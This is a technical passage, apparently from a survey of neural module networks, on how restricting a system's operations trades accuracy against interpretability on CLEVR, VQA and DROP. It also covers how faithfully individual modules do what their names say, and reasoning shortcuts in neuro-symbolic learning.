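CLEVR suits restricted systems because every question in it was generated from a fixed list of functions. The module networks that scored well on it used that list, or one close to it, as their operations, so every question had a complete program. People who write their own questions are not limited to these functions, so a system with fixed operations may have no program for what they ask.

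A short argument suggests that restricting a system can never help. Let H_R be the set of functions that a restricted system can compute, H_U the set for an unrestricted system, and R(f) the error rate of a function f on all the questions that the system might receive. If every function in H_R is also in H_U, then

min R(f) over H_U ≤ min R(f) over H_R

The best function in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so the restricted system's lowest attainable error cannot be below that of the system with the larger set.

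This compares the best function in each set, though, and training rarely finds either. Call the best function of any kind f\*, the best one that the system can represent f_H, the one that fits its n training examples best f_n, and the one that training actually produces f̂. The gap between f̂ and f\* is then the sum of three errors:

- Approximation error, R(f_H) − R(f\*), comes from functions that the system cannot represent.
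- Estimation error, R(f_n) − R(f_H), arises because the function that fits the examples best may not be the best on new questions.
- Optimisation error, R(f̂) − R(f_n), arises because training may stop at a function other than the one that fits best.

Removing functions can only raise the approximation error or leave it unchanged. It usually lowers the estimation error, because fewer of the remaining functions fit the examples by accident. The effect on optimisation can go either way. A fixed formula for counting spares training the work of finding one, but a parser that has to choose between discrete programs is hard to train, because gradients cannot pass through the choice. With invented numbers, in percentage points of error, the totals might look like this:

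| System and training data | Approximation | Estimation | Optimisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| restricted, few examples | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| unrestricted, few examples | 2 | 15 | 1 | 18 |
| restricted, many examples | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.5 |
| unrestricted, many examples | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Some evidence from real systems fits this pattern. Gupta and colleagues compared their module network for text with MTMSN, a black-box reading model, and found that the module network's advantage was clearest when both had only 10% to 25% of the training data. But the module network, unlike MTMSN, also had hand-written patterns that supplied programs for 10% of its training questions and the expected output of some modules for 5%, so its advantage on small data may come partly from these hints.

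The premise that H_R lies inside H_U is also false for many pairs of actual systems. A module network gets deeper as the question gets longer, whereas many holistic networks apply the same number of steps to every question. Andreas and colleagues gave this as a reason for their design, since a question can require a potentially unbounded number of steps. A module system may also include exact operations that the other system lacks. For example, if a passage mentions field goals of 47 and 49 yards, a system with an addition module can return their sum, 96, but a reading model that answers only by copying words from the passage cannot. Systems may also differ in their image networks or training labels, and then neither set need contain the other.

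The premise is closest to true when the larger system is the smaller one plus a component that training can turn off. Andreas and colleagues ran such a comparison on photographs.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

Even if the premise holds, the loss may be tiny. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and argues that many people assume the conflict without demonstrating it. One of her examples is a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that places different kinds of model along a smooth trade-off curve. The chart has no units on its axes and is not based on data. Rudin adds that anyone can produce a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse, but that analysts would not do this on a real problem.

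Her positive evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past crimes. She reports that simple methods such as logistic regression often perform about as well as deep networks on such data. A three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that is widely used in US courts and requires more than 130 factors.

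She also objects to comparing models on a dataset that never changes. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Improving the data made a much larger difference, and the team could do that because they understood their models well enough to spot errors and false assumptions. Similarly, looking at their model's masks led Mascharka and colleagues to use a finer spatial grid.

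The number of good models gives a more general reason to expect small losses. If many different functions come within one percentage point of the best error, at least one of them may be simple enough to read. A restricted system that can represent that function loses at most one point. This is compatible with the inclusion argument, which does not determine the size of the loss. But a million neural networks that differ only in their weights do not help if none of them computes the same function as a short program.

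For images and text, it is less clear that any of the good models is readable. A single pixel means very little, so a system has to construct meaningful features before it can apply simple rules. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, though she maintains that some forms of it do not reduce accuracy. NS-VQA's results on CLEVR support her, since its tables of objects are the kind of data she has in mind. But its designers knew which columns the questions would need, and nobody has such a list for open-ended questions about photographs. Rudin therefore gives good reason not to treat the trade-off as a law, but weaker reason to expect it to be small for open-ended questions.

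### Modules alone on photographs

Incomplete coverage puts a ceiling on accuracy. If the operations can express a share c of the questions, and the system guesses correctly on a share g of the rest, its accuracy cannot exceed

c + (1 − c) · g

With 80% coverage and one lucky guess in four, for example, the limit is 85%, however well the modules work.

Andreas and colleagues tested their original network on the VQA dataset of photographs with questions that people had written. Besides the full system, they tested the modules without the recurrent network, which is of a common type called an LSTM (long short-term memory). They also listed earlier results for an LSTM that received only the question and for a holistic model that received the question and the picture. The figures are percentages from 2015:

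| System | Yes or no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| modules alone | 69.4 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 42.7 |
| LSTM alone, question only | 78.2 | 35.7 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| holistic model, question and picture | 78.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| modules joined to an LSTM | 77.7 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 54.8 |

The modules did worse on every type of question than the LSTM alone, even though only the modules had access to the picture. Adding the modules to the LSTM raised its score by 12.7 points on the "other" questions, which ask for things such as an object or a colour, and that gain must come mainly from the picture. The holistic model also used the picture and came within 1.1 points of the combined system overall.

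Adding the LSTM raised the modules' score by 12.1 points. The combined system can learn to give the LSTM almost no weight, so it can represent nearly everything the modules can represent alone, and the inclusion argument applies almost exactly. However, missing operations do not account for the whole gain. Andreas and colleagues concluded from the training accuracy that the modules had overfitted on yes-or-no questions, which is an estimation error, and proposed redesigning the measure module to reduce it.

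Part of the problem was the programs. For example, the question about the work day got the program be(people, likely), when the group wanted is(people, work). The faulty program gives the network one attend module that should mark the people and another that should mark whatever in the picture is "likely". Training cannot make that second step sensible. Even is(people, work) is crude, since it leaves out "day" and how the people and the work are related.

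The modules cannot recover what the parser discards. The parser turned both "What type of cakes were they?" and "What type of cake is it?" into type(cake). The lost detail was probably harmless there, but not when the answer had to be either "kite" or "kites". Among the first 50 parses in the training set, the researchers judged that 80% to 90% of the questions about simple properties of objects were parsed correctly. Parses of more complicated questions were more likely to include irrelevant words.

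### A bypass around the modules

The LSTM is a bypass, meaning it produces an answer without going through the chain of modules. The program and the masks therefore do not account for the whole answer.

Written as a formula, the weighted average of its prediction and that of the modules is

p(y) ∝ p_modules(y)^w · p_LSTM(y)^(1−w)

Suppose a photograph shows a black bear and the question asks for its colour. The modules find the bear and give black a probability of 0.6, brown 0.3 and white 0.1. The LSTM has learned that bears are usually brown, so it gives brown 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. With equal weights, the final probabilities are about 59% for brown, 29% for black and 12% for white. Someone inspecting this run will see a correct program and a mask on the right animal, but neither explains the wrong answer.

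The weight w depends on the question and the picture, so the LSTM may decide one answer and hardly affect the next. Berlot-Attwell notes that the weights at least indicate the system's relative confidence in its two parts. A person could use them to judge how far to trust the masks as an explanation. In the published version, however, Andreas and colleagues added the LSTM's output to the vector from the last module and passed the sum through another layer to predict the answer. That version therefore has no separate LSTM answer and no single weight to read.

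Some of the mistakes seem to come from a bypass. The system placed a horse in a pen when the horse was in a barn, a reasonable guess for someone who hasn't seen the photograph. Berlot-Attwell reports that this network commonly fails by giving plausible answers unrelated to the image.

In 2017, Hu and colleagues removed the separate predictor but gave each module a weighted summary of the question's words, so a module can use words that the program leaves out. Everything still passes through the modules, but Berlot-Attwell points out that this access to the question makes the program a coarser explanation. A person has to look at which words each module weighted most and guess how it used them.

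Designers of text systems may also be tempted to add an operation that answers directly from the encoded passage, as Subramanian and colleagues later did with their extract-answer module. Gupta and colleagues expected that, with such an operation, the network that encodes the passage would learn to do complex reasoning internally, where nobody can follow it. They also expected the system to use the readable modules less, even on questions those modules could handle. It is hard to train a system to avoid this shortcut when most questions have no program label. A bypass therefore raises expressivity but can make the rest of the system less interpretable, even though the modules and their names stay the same.

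### Questions from people about CLEVR's pictures

The VQA results reflect two difficulties at once, because both the photographs and the questions are more varied than CLEVR's. Johnson and colleagues separated them by keeping CLEVR's pictures and asking online workers to write new questions that would be hard for a smart robot to answer. The workers saw examples from CLEVR and could write only questions whose answers occur in CLEVR. Three other workers tried each question, and the group removed those that a majority got wrong. This left 17,817 questions for training, 7,202 for validation and 7,145 for testing, each about a different picture.

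The test is still fairly easy for a fixed set of operations. The questions need no common-sense knowledge, the example questions probably encouraged people to write similar ones, and no question could require a new kind of answer. Even so, the accuracy of Johnson and colleagues' module network, trained with 18,000 programs, fell from 95.4% on ordinary CLEVR questions to 54.0% on the human-written ones. The best holistic baseline reached 50.4% on the human-written questions.

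They then trained the parser further on the new questions but kept the modules fixed, because they thought they had too little data to change both. The new questions came with answers but no programs, so the parser had to discover by trial and error which programs led to correct answers. Accuracy rose to 66.6%, compared with 57.6% for the best baseline after further training. The baselines were holistic models from 2017 or earlier, so this 9-point lead is little evidence of how the method compares with stronger ones.

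Since the modules did not change, the whole gain of 12.6 points came from choosing better programs. Much of the initial failure therefore came from misinterpreting the wording. The parser learned, for instance, to connect "box", a word that does not occur in CLEVR's questions, with an existing module. Other questions used familiar words such as "left" and "right" in senses that did not quite match those in CLEVR's generated questions.

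When the available modules could not express a question, the parser often used them to build a program for a slightly different question, which sometimes had the same answer. This substitution makes the system less accurate, but anyone who reads the program can see that it does not match the question. Readers have no such check when an LSTM handles what the modules cannot express.

Some questions could not be expressed even approximately. Johnson and colleagues give the example "What color is the object with a unique shape?", for which there is no module. The system still got 33.4% of questions wrong, but this figure does not measure coverage, because they do not report how many of these errors come from missing operations and how many from poor parsing.

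### A quarter of DROP

The text dataset DROP gives a more direct comparison, because researchers have tested the same kind of system with and without the questions outside its range. Gupta and colleagues put the subset that they chose to suit their modules at 25% of DROP. (It is about 23% if one counts all 96,567 questions.) They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one:

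| Questions | Module network | MTMSN |
|---|---|---|
| the selected subset | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| all of DROP's validation questions | 65.4 | 72.8 |

For the second row, they added a simple module for addition and subtraction and trained on the full range of questions. The module network went from 0.9 points ahead of MTMSN to 7.4 points behind it. The restriction therefore did not reduce overall performance on questions that the operations covered, but reduced it substantially on the rest. MTMSN is also somewhat restricted. Gupta and colleagues describe models of its type as choosing among a set of predefined programs without showing intermediate steps, so the 7.4-point gap may understate the effect of restricting the operations.

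Gupta and colleagues looked through the system's mistakes and traced a significant majority to operations it lacked. "Which racial groups are smaller than 2%?" requires a filter that compares numbers with a limit given in the question. "Which quarterback threw the most touchdown passes?" requires a running tally for each player. Finding how many points a team fell behind requires the other team's score, which the question never mentions. The researchers could see how to build the first operation but were unsure how to design readable modules for the other two.

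Other failures occur because the parser writes the program from the question alone, although the right program sometimes depends on the passage. For "How many touchdown passes did Tom Brady throw in the season?", the parser produces count(find). But the passage states the total, so the system should have looked it up. The same question could require counting if the passage listed the touchdowns one by one, yet the parser has to choose the same program for both passages.

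Even when an operation exists, it may not cover everything that its name suggests. The count module can return only the numbers from 0 to 9, and on counting questions in the selected subset the module network scored 55.7, compared with 61.6 for MTMSN. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Neural Module Networks to Do Arithmetic*, sorted its counting errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of counting errors |
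|---|---|
| another module, such as find or filter, selected the wrong text | 25% |
| the question needed arithmetic or a condition | 17.5% |
| wrong program | 16.5% |
| miscounted key words, for example by failing to return zero | 15% |
| counted "two field goals" or "a pair of field goals" as one | 15% |
| counted an attempt that failed | 7.5% |
| other | 3.5% |

The count module counts stretches of text, which approximates counting events reasonably well as long as the passage mentions each event once. But a person who writes count(find) means to count the events themselves, so a question can have a good program and still require something the modules don't compute.

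When the training data includes questions without a suitable program, the available modules learn to perform the missing operation. Gupta and colleagues found that this made the modules worse at their intended jobs, so they restricted most of their work to the subset.

### Adding arithmetic

According to Chen and colleagues, addition and subtraction questions make up nearly 40% of DROP. Their starting point was Gupta and colleagues' network without any arithmetic. When a question asked for the combined length of a kicker's field goals in the first two quarters, which were 47 and 49 yards long, that network produced a program for finding one number and answered 47. Chen and colleagues added modules that made a better program possible:

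addition(find-num(find), find-num(find))

Each find-num module returns a probability for every number in the passage. Call these N₁(a) and N₂(b). The addition module considers all pairs and computes

p(result = r) = sum of N₁(a) · N₂(b) over all pairs with a + b = r

Suppose that N₁ gives 47 a probability of 0.9 and 49 a probability of 0.1, while N₂ gives 49 a probability of 0.8 and 47 a probability of 0.2. The probability that the sum is 96 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The other results are 94, with a probability of 0.18, and 98, with a probability of 0.08. The formula is exact and has no learned parameters, and a person can read both its inputs and its output. It is also differentiable, so training can still use a wrong answer to correct the choice of numbers.

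Nesting the existing modules handles calculations with three numbers without a new module. To find how many more Greek citizens a census recorded than Albanian and Bulgarian citizens combined, the program adds the Albanian and Bulgarian counts and subtracts the sum from the Greek count. The result, 9,346,529, does not appear in the passage. Nesting lengthens the messages between modules, since a passage with 20 numbers allows up to 210 different sums of two, and up to 4,200 combinations of such a sum with a third number.

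Chen and colleagues also let some modules use the question during execution. The original module for finding an event's date received only the passage, and sometimes picked the date of a similar event. The new version mixes information from both, with 60% of the weight on the question, and raised F1 on date comparisons from 79.2 to 84.9. They tested the two changes separately on Gupta and colleagues' subset with more than 5,000 arithmetic questions added:

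| System | F1, all questions |
|---|---|
| original modules | 57.5 |
| with question information only | 61.4 |
| with arithmetic modules only | 74.3 |
| with both | 75.2 |
| NumNet | 72.3 |

NumNet, a network designed for numerical reasoning that does not produce a readable program, scored 67.6 on the arithmetic questions. The extended system scored 66.4 on the same questions, and the original modules scored 0.7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the overall comparison favors the extended system over the original modules, because more than a fifth of the test questions required an operation that those modules did not have. Missing operations limit the overall score, since a system that fails all 553 arithmetic questions out of 2,547 cannot score above about 78.

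The new modules also did not cover most of DROP's arithmetic. The group used patterns in the wording to select questions that needed two or three numbers, but found only about one in seven of the questions implied by their 40% figure. Addition questions were especially hard to select because the wording may not show how many numbers to add. For "How many total yards did Roethlisberger get in the game?", that depends on how many plays the passage describes. Including the arithmetic questions expanded the subset from 23% to about 29% of DROP.

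### The cost of each new operation

A larger set of operations gives the parser more possible programs. Ten operations allow a million sequences of six steps, and twelve allow almost three million. Rules about types remove many of these. For example, the parser of Gupta and colleagues rules out any program that passes a date to a module that takes a number. But there were still too many programs to try them all, so during training the system evaluated only those that the parser ranked highest. If none of them leads to the correct answer, the system learns little from the question. The concept learner of Mao and colleagues avoided an open search by taking templates from CLEVR's correct programs, which Berlot-Attwell takes as a sign that the method will have trouble with richer sets of operations.

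More operations also create more ways to reach the right answer for the wrong reason. In the passage with field goals of 47 and 49 yards, the correct program for finding how many field goals the kicker made counts them and returns 2. A system with a subtraction module can also compute 49 − 47 = 2. Training on the answer alone rewards both programs equally, and only other questions with different numbers can show which one is wrong.

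Chen and colleagues may have met this kind of difficulty. Their additions raised the score on the expanded dataset, but they report that the extra question types and training data did not improve results on the original subset. They suspect that the parser became worse at writing programs once its options included arithmetic ones, but they did not test this directly.

Each new operation also needs training examples. Chen and colleagues had 4,440 training questions with two numbers and 259 with three, and their system scored 67.9 on the first kind and 41.2 on the second. The shortage of examples is probably only part of the reason, because longer programs are also harder. NumNet also scored much lower on questions with three numbers, at 35.8. Sharing modules makes the shortage less severe. When the group trained on addition questions alone, the system scored 41.2 on a test of addition and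 subtraction. Adding the original subset, which contains no arithmetic questions, to the training data raised this to 51.5. Those questions presumably helped train the find and find-num modules to select events and numbers, which arithmetic also requires.

The biggest drawback may be that people have to design the modules by hand. Gupta and colleagues had to decide what each module receives and returns, write formulas that let gradients through, and train the count module on artificial data first. They also added a training objective that encourages modules to look for a number, a date or a related phrase within ten words of the event it belongs to. Without this objective, one version of the system dropped from 73.1 to 57.3 F1, and the version that used BERT, a pretrained language model, failed to train. People who add an operation may therefore need to work out how to train it as well as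 what it should compute.

Some of this work can be automated. In *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks*, Pahuja, Fu and colleagues (2019) used training to learn how to combine elementary arithmetic operators into modules. Their system performed about as well as ones with hand-designed modules. However, learning a module's internal structure is easier than identifying the need for a new one. In 2017, Johnson and colleagues described automatically discovering new modules without program labels as an open problem.

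They suggested a different way to extend coverage, which is to add general control structures instead of one module for every new skill. With a loop and a condition, the question about the object with a unique shape needs no new visual module:

```
for shape in [cube, sphere, cylinder]:
    if count(filter[shape](scene)) == 1:
        return color(filter[shape](scene))
```

Every step remains readable, and the same two structures would work for many other questions. But a parser that can write loops must search through far more programs, and Johnson and colleagues left learning such programs from limited supervision to future work. Later systems avoided much of that search by having language models write general-purpose code, which already includes loops and conditions.

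## When modules do not do what their names say

A person who reads a module's output usually relies on its name. The name find[dogs] suggests that the module marks every dog in the picture, but training on answers alone does not ensure this. Take the sentence "There are two black dogs", with the program

equal(count(filter[black](find[dogs])), 2)

If find[dogs] returns every dog, filter[black] removes the ones that are not black. If find[dogs] has learned to return only black dogs, filter[black] has nothing to remove. The count is the same either way, so training on this sentence does not favour the first behaviour.

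Let D be the set of dogs in the picture, B the set of black things and F the set that find[dogs] returns. The count depends only on F ∩ B, the part of F that is black. Any F with F ∩ B = D ∩ B therefore gives the right answer, including one that leaves out the brown dogs or adds a white cat.

Other sentences discourage this kind of error, though the effect can be weak. "All the dogs are black" becomes equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))). If find[dogs] returned exactly the black dogs, the two counts would always agree and the answer would always be "true". But Subramanian and colleagues show a case with two dogs, one of them not black, in which their basic network correctly answered "false" although find[dogs] had missed a dog. This can happen because find[dogs] outputs probabilities. A dog with a probability of 0.4 counts as missed but still adds 0.4 to the first count,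 which may be enough to make the two counts differ.

### Scoring each module

Subramanian and colleagues (2020) measure what they call module-wise faithfulness by comparing each module's output with what a person would expect from its name. Earlier work had mostly relied on examples that looked right, apart from Mascharka and colleagues' scores for masks on CLEVR and a study in which people rated how clear the steps were. Subramanian and colleagues gave the network the correct program in every faithfulness test, so that a parser's mistake could not count against a module. The program itself can also be wrong. Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *ViUniT* that models which answer questions about pictures by writing programs produce an incorrect program in 33% of the cases they answer correctly.

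For photographs, the group used NLVR2, in which a model judges whether a sentence is true of two pictures. A detector proposes 36 boxes per picture, and LXMERT, a pretrained network that processes words and boxes together, computes a feature vector for each box. The modules return a probability for every box. In 536 examples, experts drew the correct boxes for every step that used one of four modules: find, filter, with-relation (which keeps objects that stand in some relation to others) and relocate (which moves from one object to another, such as from a dog to its tongue).

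A module selects a box if it gives it a probability above 0.5. A selected box and a drawn box match if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. Then

- precision = selected boxes that match a drawn box / all selected boxes
- recall = drawn boxes that match a selected box / all drawn boxes
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are three dogs and find[dogs] selects two boxes on the first dog, one on the second and one on a bush. Precision is 3/4, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.71. The best possible average F1 is 0.89 rather than 1 because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box for an object.

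On DROP, each module returns probabilities over the words of a passage. The group marked the correct stretches of text for 215 questions and scored a module by

I = −Σᵢ log(total probability on stretch i)

Lower scores are better. If a passage mentions field goals of 47 and 49 yards, find[field goals] should mark both. Splitting the probability evenly between them gives a score of −2 · log 0.5 ≈ 1.39, while putting 0.99 on the longer one and 0.01 on the other gives 4.62. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the lowest possible score for N separate stretches of text is N · log N, which is 0 only when N = 1. The absolute scores are therefore hard to interpret, but differences between systems on the same questions are informative.

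### Three ways to count

Every NLVR2 program in the study has a count module near the top, since even the test for existence is a count compared with one. The answer reaches the other modules in training only through this module, so its design affects what they learn. Subramanian and colleagues tried three versions, writing pᵢ for the probability of box i and vᵢ for its visual features:

| Count module | Computation | Accuracy | Faithfulness F1 |
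|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | FF₁(LayerNorm(FF₂(Σ pᵢvᵢ))) | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | Σ pᵢ | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | groups overlapping boxes, then counts | 69.6% | 0.28 |

FF₁ and FF₂ are small neural networks, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers between them. LXMERT without any modules, trained and tested on the same examples, reached 71.7%. Layer-count's score was within half a point of that, but its modules hardly ever did what their names describe. Across all the boxes in the test set, only about 7% of those its modules selected were correct.

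Differentiating the count with respect to one probability helps to explain the contrast. For Sum-count,

∂count/∂pᵢ = 1

Training raises every box's probability when the count is too low and lowers them all when it is too high. The find module uses the same weights for all boxes in all pictures, so it cannot set each probability separately. The most reliable way to get the counts right across thousands of pictures is to give high probabilities to the things the sentence refers to.

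For Layer-count, write g for the learned part and s for Σ pᵢvᵢ. Then

∂count/∂pᵢ = ∇g(s) · vᵢ

so the signal that reaches find depends on what g has learned. In an extreme case, find gives every box the same probability, and s is just the sum of all the features times a constant. LXMERT has already combined these features with the sentence, so they may well contain enough information for g to work out the number of dogs. Once g does this, the answers are right, the training error is small, and little remains of the signal that would have corrected find. The group found a case much like this, in which find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes and Layer-count still returned the correct number, three.

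Sum-count can't take over the search for dogs, but it counts overlapping boxes twice and adds up the small probabilities of boxes with no dog in them. Graph-count, a design from earlier work on counting, treats each box as a node in a graph and learns to prune links and merge overlapping boxes. Because it has fewer than 300 parameters and does not receive the visual features, it can correct both faults without being able to recognise a dog.

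Replacing Layer-count with Sum-count lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Graph-count recovered 1.2 of those points at the same level of faithfulness, so part of the loss came from Sum-count's crude formula and not from the need to keep count simple. Whether Sum-count or Graph-count is more faithful depends on how faithfulness is scored. The figures above average F1 over examples. Pooling all boxes gives 0.21 for both, and averaging over single uses of a module gives 0.48 for Sum-count and 0.43 for Graph-count. Layer-count is the least faithful under every method, with scores from 0.11 to 0.39.

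### Words that contain their neighbours

Even with Graph-count, the F1 of 0.28 is far below the ceiling of 0.89. Part of this gap comes from the word vectors that the modules receive. For "red car", the program is filter[red](find[car]), and find receives only the vector for "car". But LXMERT computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the vector for "car" can also contain information about "red". The find module can then learn to look for red cars, which makes filter redundant.

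In one of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in a picture. The sentence contained the word "eating", and the group suspected that the module was selecting only llamas that were eating, of which there were none. Berlot-Attwell describes the same problem in the 2017 network of Hu and colleagues. In "red objects left of the cube", the module relate[left] may learn to find objects that are both to the left and red, which would make its name misleading.

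The first remedy is to hide the other words. For find[car], the group ran LXMERT on the word "car" alone. With this change, the module found the llamas. Faithfulness rose from 0.28 to 0.33, but accuracy fell from 69.6% to 67.3%, the lowest of any version. A plausible reason for the drop is that a module sometimes needs the context, for instance to tell whether "top" means a piece of clothing or a position.

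The second remedy is to train find and filter on labelled steps before the main training. GQA contains questions such as "Are there any red cars?", whose programs need only these two modules, and its photographs come with labelled objects. The group labelled a proposed box as positive if its overlap with a correct object was above 0.75 (on the same measure of shared area) and as negative if the overlap was below 0.25. They then trained the modules on both these labels and the answers. The later training on NLVR2 used no step labels.

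| Version | Accuracy | Overall F1 | find | filter | with-relation | relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Graph-count, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Graph-count, pretrained steps | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Graph-count, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
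| best possible | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Pretraining alone improved faithfulness without changing accuracy. With both remedies, faithfulness was more than four times that of Layer-count, and accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Subramanian and colleagues call this drop minimal. It is small, but probably not due to chance. If they measured accuracy on all 5,772 development examples for which they had programs, each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points from sampling. They tested the difference in faithfulness for statistical significance, but report no such test for accuracy.

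The most faithful version still reached only about half of the ceiling, and its faithfulness depended heavily on the object. On average, find[dogs] scored 0.71, while "barbell" scored 0.29, "roll of toilet paper" 0.22 and "safety pin" 0.05. Dogs are far more common than safety pins in NLVR2. The relocate module did not benefit at all on this measure, perhaps because its targets, such as tongues and spots, cover only 7% of the picture on average, compared with 19% for find's targets.

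Some of the shortfall is due to the test. A selected box that overlaps the correct one slightly too little counts as an error. Removing the penalty for these near misses raised the best version's score to 0.62 and Layer-count's to 0.25. Some of the "correct" programs were also needlessly complicated. For a brown dog with its tongue out, the program searches for the brown dog, searches separately for the tongue of a brown dog, then relates the two, although the second search would have been enough.

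### Bypasses and step labels on text

The experiments on DROP changed the set of operations and the supervision. In the first pair of versions, the network had to learn its programs from answers alone. In the other three, it received correct programs for 4,000 training questions. Answer F1 covers DROP's whole development set:

| Version | Answer F1 | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
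| no program labels, with extract-answer | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| no program labels, without extract-answer | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| program labels, no step labels | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| program labels, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| program labels and step labels | 65.7 | 6.5 |

Adding the extract-answer bypass raised answer F1 by 2.7 points and made the other modules less faithful, as Gupta and colleagues had expected. The score for find worsened from 8.1 to 13.3. One reason, according to Subramanian and colleagues, is that the readable modules get no training from a question when the parser chooses extract-answer for it.

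Step labels improved both faithfulness and answer F1. The labels came from hand-written heuristics for matching numbers and dates to events, and they applied only to the modules that find numbers and dates. Other modules also became more faithful: find improved from 13.7 to 7.6 and filter from 16.9 to 10.7. These modules feed their outputs into the labelled ones, so labelling the correct number at one step also constrains the steps before it. The 0.4-point gain in answer F1 is too small to mean much, but faithfulness improved without lowering F1.

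Replacing Layer-count or removing extract-answer can lower accuracy because it shrinks the set of functions that the network can represent, and may exclude some of the best ones. Step labels leave that set unchanged and only influence which function training picks from it. If several functions give equally good answers, picking one with correct steps need not reduce accuracy, though producing the labels takes work.

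One result in the table is harder to interpret. Subramanian and colleagues argue that a missing operation makes the remaining modules less faithful because they have to do its work. They write that without the sorting and comparison modules, faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4". That score is worse than the 6.5 achieved with step labels but better than the 11.2 achieved without them. They do not specify whether the version without sorting had step labels. If it did, removing the operations hurt both answer F1 and faithfulness. If it did not, removing them lowered answer F1 by 1.5 points but made the modules more faithful, the opposite of the claim.

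Their wording suggests the first reading, and they show an example in which find[touchdown run], trained without a sorting module, misses a two-yard touchdown. The argument is sensible, but this row does not settle it. A later study of the same kind of network found that having the operation available does not guarantee that modules do what their names say.

### Do faithful modules cope better with new questions?

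A module that does its own job should keep working when a new program combines it with others. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 with three splits: training on programs of at most seven modules and testing on longer ones, training on programs with at most one filter and testing on those with two or more, and training on programs that never combine filter with with-relation and testing on those that always do. More faithful versions did no better, and the least faithful one, with Layer-count, tended to do best. But even the most faithful version had a faithfulness score of only 0.47, so its new programs were still combining faulty modules, and the result is weak evidence about networks whose modules work.

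On DROP, the group trained the network on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested it on minimums and "less than", with correct programs supplied. The network scored 32.3 F1 without step labels and 78.3 with them. This split is well suited to exposing a collapsed step. If every training question about touchdowns asks for the longest, find[touchdown] can learn to return only the longest, and find-min-num then cannot return the shortest because it never receives it.

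More recent work has also found a benefit in other architectures. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models*, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning steps and found that greater faithfulness predicted better out-of-distribution generalization. They measured whether each step fits what is in view at that point and whether the model's behaviour changes when the visual evidence does. The study concerns written steps and a broader idea of faithfulness, so it does not overturn the result on NLVR2, which compared only three networks.

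### Why answers leave the steps open

The black dogs are an example of a general problem. Researchers who study neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural perception with fixed rules, call it a reasoning shortcut. The 2023 paper *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* defines this as a solution that fits the training answers as well as possible but whose intermediate concepts differ from the true ones.

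*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the car's perception network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should. The mistake causes no wrong decisions until someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance then drives on when there are pedestrians in the road. More data does not help, even if the training set contains every combination of lights and pedestrians, because a correct network and the faulty one lead to the same decision for the car in every case.

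A theorem by Yang and colleagues, which Marconato and colleagues review, makes this precise. It concerns the number of concept combinations that the rules exclude for each answer, averaged over the training data. If C is the set of possible combinations, this average is at most |C| − 1, which it reaches only if each answer leaves a single combination possible. Whenever the average is lower, there is a perception network with no error on answers and unlimited error on concepts.

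The concepts green light, red light and pedestrian can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The answer "go" rules out seven of them and "stop" rules out one. If the two answers are equally common, an answer rules out four combinations on average, well below the seven needed to identify the right one. A count of objects leaves even more possibilities. With 36 boxes, 7,140 different selections contain exactly three, and an NLVR2 answer gives only whether the sentence is true, not the count.

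The theorem assumes that the perception network could learn any mapping from pictures to concepts, so one possible remedy is to restrict the network. Suppose that the task is to add two handwritten digits, and that the same network reads each digit without access to the other. A network that learns to give correct sums must then read the digits correctly, because two copies of a digit c add up to 2c, which is different for each c. The same restriction fails if the digits are only 0 and 1 and the task is to say whether they differ, because a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gives the right answer every time.

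Hiding the other words from find[car] is a restriction of this kind, since it limits what the module can base its output on. In this setting, a loss of expressivity makes the name of a step trustworthy. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem by examining whether the rules allow exactly one assignment of meanings to concepts. It traces shortcuts to symmetries, such as two concepts that can be swapped without breaking any rule. A designer could in principle check for such symmetries before training.

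### Making questions agree with one another

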